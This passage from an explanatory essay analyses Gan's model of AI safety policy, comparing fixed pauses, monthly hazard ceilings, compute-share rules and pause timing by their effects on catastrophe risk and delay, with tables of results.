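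Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Research therefore has to halve it 5.8 times. Even with all the lab's computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. If research is only a fraction a as productive as Gan's fitted value, it takes 17.2/a months. That fits into 30 months only if:

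a ≥ 17.2/30 ≈ 0.57.

A government that can't rule out a lower value can't promise to meet both the ceiling and the deadline, whatever policy it chooses. Changing the order of the research wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the lab learns as fast as possible throughout.

A real policy also has to leave some computing power for development. Gan's solution is to "learn, then replay". For 12 months, the lab uses all its computing power for safety research and doesn't improve its models. It then follows the original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same development needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50, and the rest can go to safety. This policy meets both promises if a is at least 0.69. If a is between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy can meet both.

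At 0.69 the total risk is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed with the fitted productivity. Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, but the cost is 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, because computing power grows so quickly that most of that value comes near the end. Gan doesn't count the people who would die because medical advances came a year late. If the government could rule out anything below the fitted value, the lab could learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39 percent of its computing power. The five-year cost would fall to 4.1 percent, and the risk would again be about 8 percent.

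Early knowledge might become less useful as models change. If it is only half as useful by the end, a policy of learning first works only if research is at least 1.07 times as productive as the fitted value, so the policy would fail even if the fitted value were right.

### Whose numbers are these?

The main inputs, including the year of available delay, are again the judgments of one group, the AI Futures Project. The group estimates that risk limits would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats those limits as a 12-month pause at the start and derives the "fitted" productivity from the estimate.

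This value is high. A cut of 8.3 percent in a month corresponds to an s of about 1.03 a year, so the limits of 0.57 and 0.69 correspond to about 0.59 and 0.71. The earlier comparison of a one-year pause with an immediate launch used values of s only up to 0.30. Someone who thinks 0.30 is the most that safety research could achieve at the usual level of effort, even with AI that automates coding, should conclude that no government can keep both promises in Gan's scenario.

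Gan reruns the model with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The limits stay at 0.57 and 0.69 because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk. This makes the result seem less dependent on p than it is. The last column below shows the same calculation with the ceiling left at 0.0492.

| Risk at full speed | Ceiling in proportion to the risk, per month | Lowest workable productivity, that ceiling | Lowest workable productivity, ceiling of 0.0492 |
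|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent would therefore find the original ceiling fairly easy to meet. Experts who disagree about p will also disagree about how hard a given ceiling is to meet.

### When should a pause start?

A 12-month pause can lower the risk in this model even if safety research achieves nothing, but only if it starts before about month 13. At the start, the lab's AI is still fairly safe, so pausing then for a year adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later passes through the most dangerous levels faster, which subtracts 0.201. The total risk falls from 75 to about 70 percent. If the pause starts at month 15, the AI that exists during that year is much more dangerous,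 and the total risk rises to about 83 percent. As before, Gan assumes that faster progress after the pause doesn't make each step more dangerous.

When safety research works, pausing remains worthwhile for longer. At the fitted productivity and the usual share of safety research, each extra month of pausing lowers the risk until about month 16, if the lab then resumes its old pace. The gains are also far larger, since a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent if the lab moves its computing power from capability research to safety research.

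Waiting to pause is clearly better only if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is also lost. If both happen, the best time to start is about month 9, when the risk is 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. That reduction is small given the chance of missing the right moment.

### What each rule leaves uncertain

A fixed pause sets the length of the delay, but the risk depends on how productive research turns out to be, while a ceiling on the monthly hazard lets the delay vary. The next table shows what happens if research is less productive than the fitted value implies. Gan adjusts the hazards so that proceeding at full speed carries a 75 percent risk in every column.

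| Rule | Fitted productivity | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause with safety research | 20% risk, 12 months late | 40%, 12 months | 54%, 12 months |
| Minimum shares of compute for safety and customers | 16%, 12 months | 40%, 12 months | 60%, 12 months |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 65%, 12 months | 82%, 25 months | 95%, 52 months |

The ceiling does badly because it limits the danger in any one month but not the number of months. A hazard held at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The table also assumes that the lab slows down only when it reaches the limit. If the lab did the research first and then replayed, it would meet the same ceiling with a total risk of about 2 percent at the fitted productivity. A government that wants a ceiling should also limit the total risk or require the research to come first.

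The rules also differ in what someone has to measure.

| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves uncertain | What someone must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause | Length of the delay | Risk after training resumes | Whether anyone is training stronger models |
| Risk ceiling | Hazard in any month | Length of the delay, total risk | The hazard itself |
| Adaptive speed limit | Highest level allowed, given the news | When the next level will be allowed, how dangerous it will be | Capability, and evidence of danger |

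A pause is easiest to check if all computing power goes to serving customers. If the spare power goes to safety research instead, checking is harder because safety research and capability research can look alike. Lifland and colleagues would avoid having to tell them apart by making companies publish nearly all the code and results produced with the computing power set aside for safety. This would discourage companies from using that power to get ahead.

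Nobody can measure the hazard directly, so two assessors who put p at 5 and 75 percent could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. A risk ceiling therefore leaves the assessor to settle the experts' disagreement.

To set a speed limit, a regulator needs a way to measure capability. Lifland and colleagues suggest combining many tests into one index, with some tests kept secret so that companies can't train for them. They would use the results to adjust the minimum shares of computing power, which is the closest of their proposals to an adaptive speed limit. The index would measure how capable a model is, but the regulator would still have to judge how dangerous that makes it.

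Gan also tests a fixed mix that needs no estimate of the hazard. The lab puts 8 percent of its computing power into capability research, 50 percent into safety and 42 percent into serving customers. Gan simulates this mix under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, including productivity at a quarter of the fitted value. In all ten, the risk falls and no milestone is more than 11.5 months late. Customers lose at most about 5 percent of their services over five years, but up to 45 percent in the first two years. The hazard peaks at 0.42 a month, far above the ceiling in the main scenario. If safety research achieved nothing, even this mix would raise the risk, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model.
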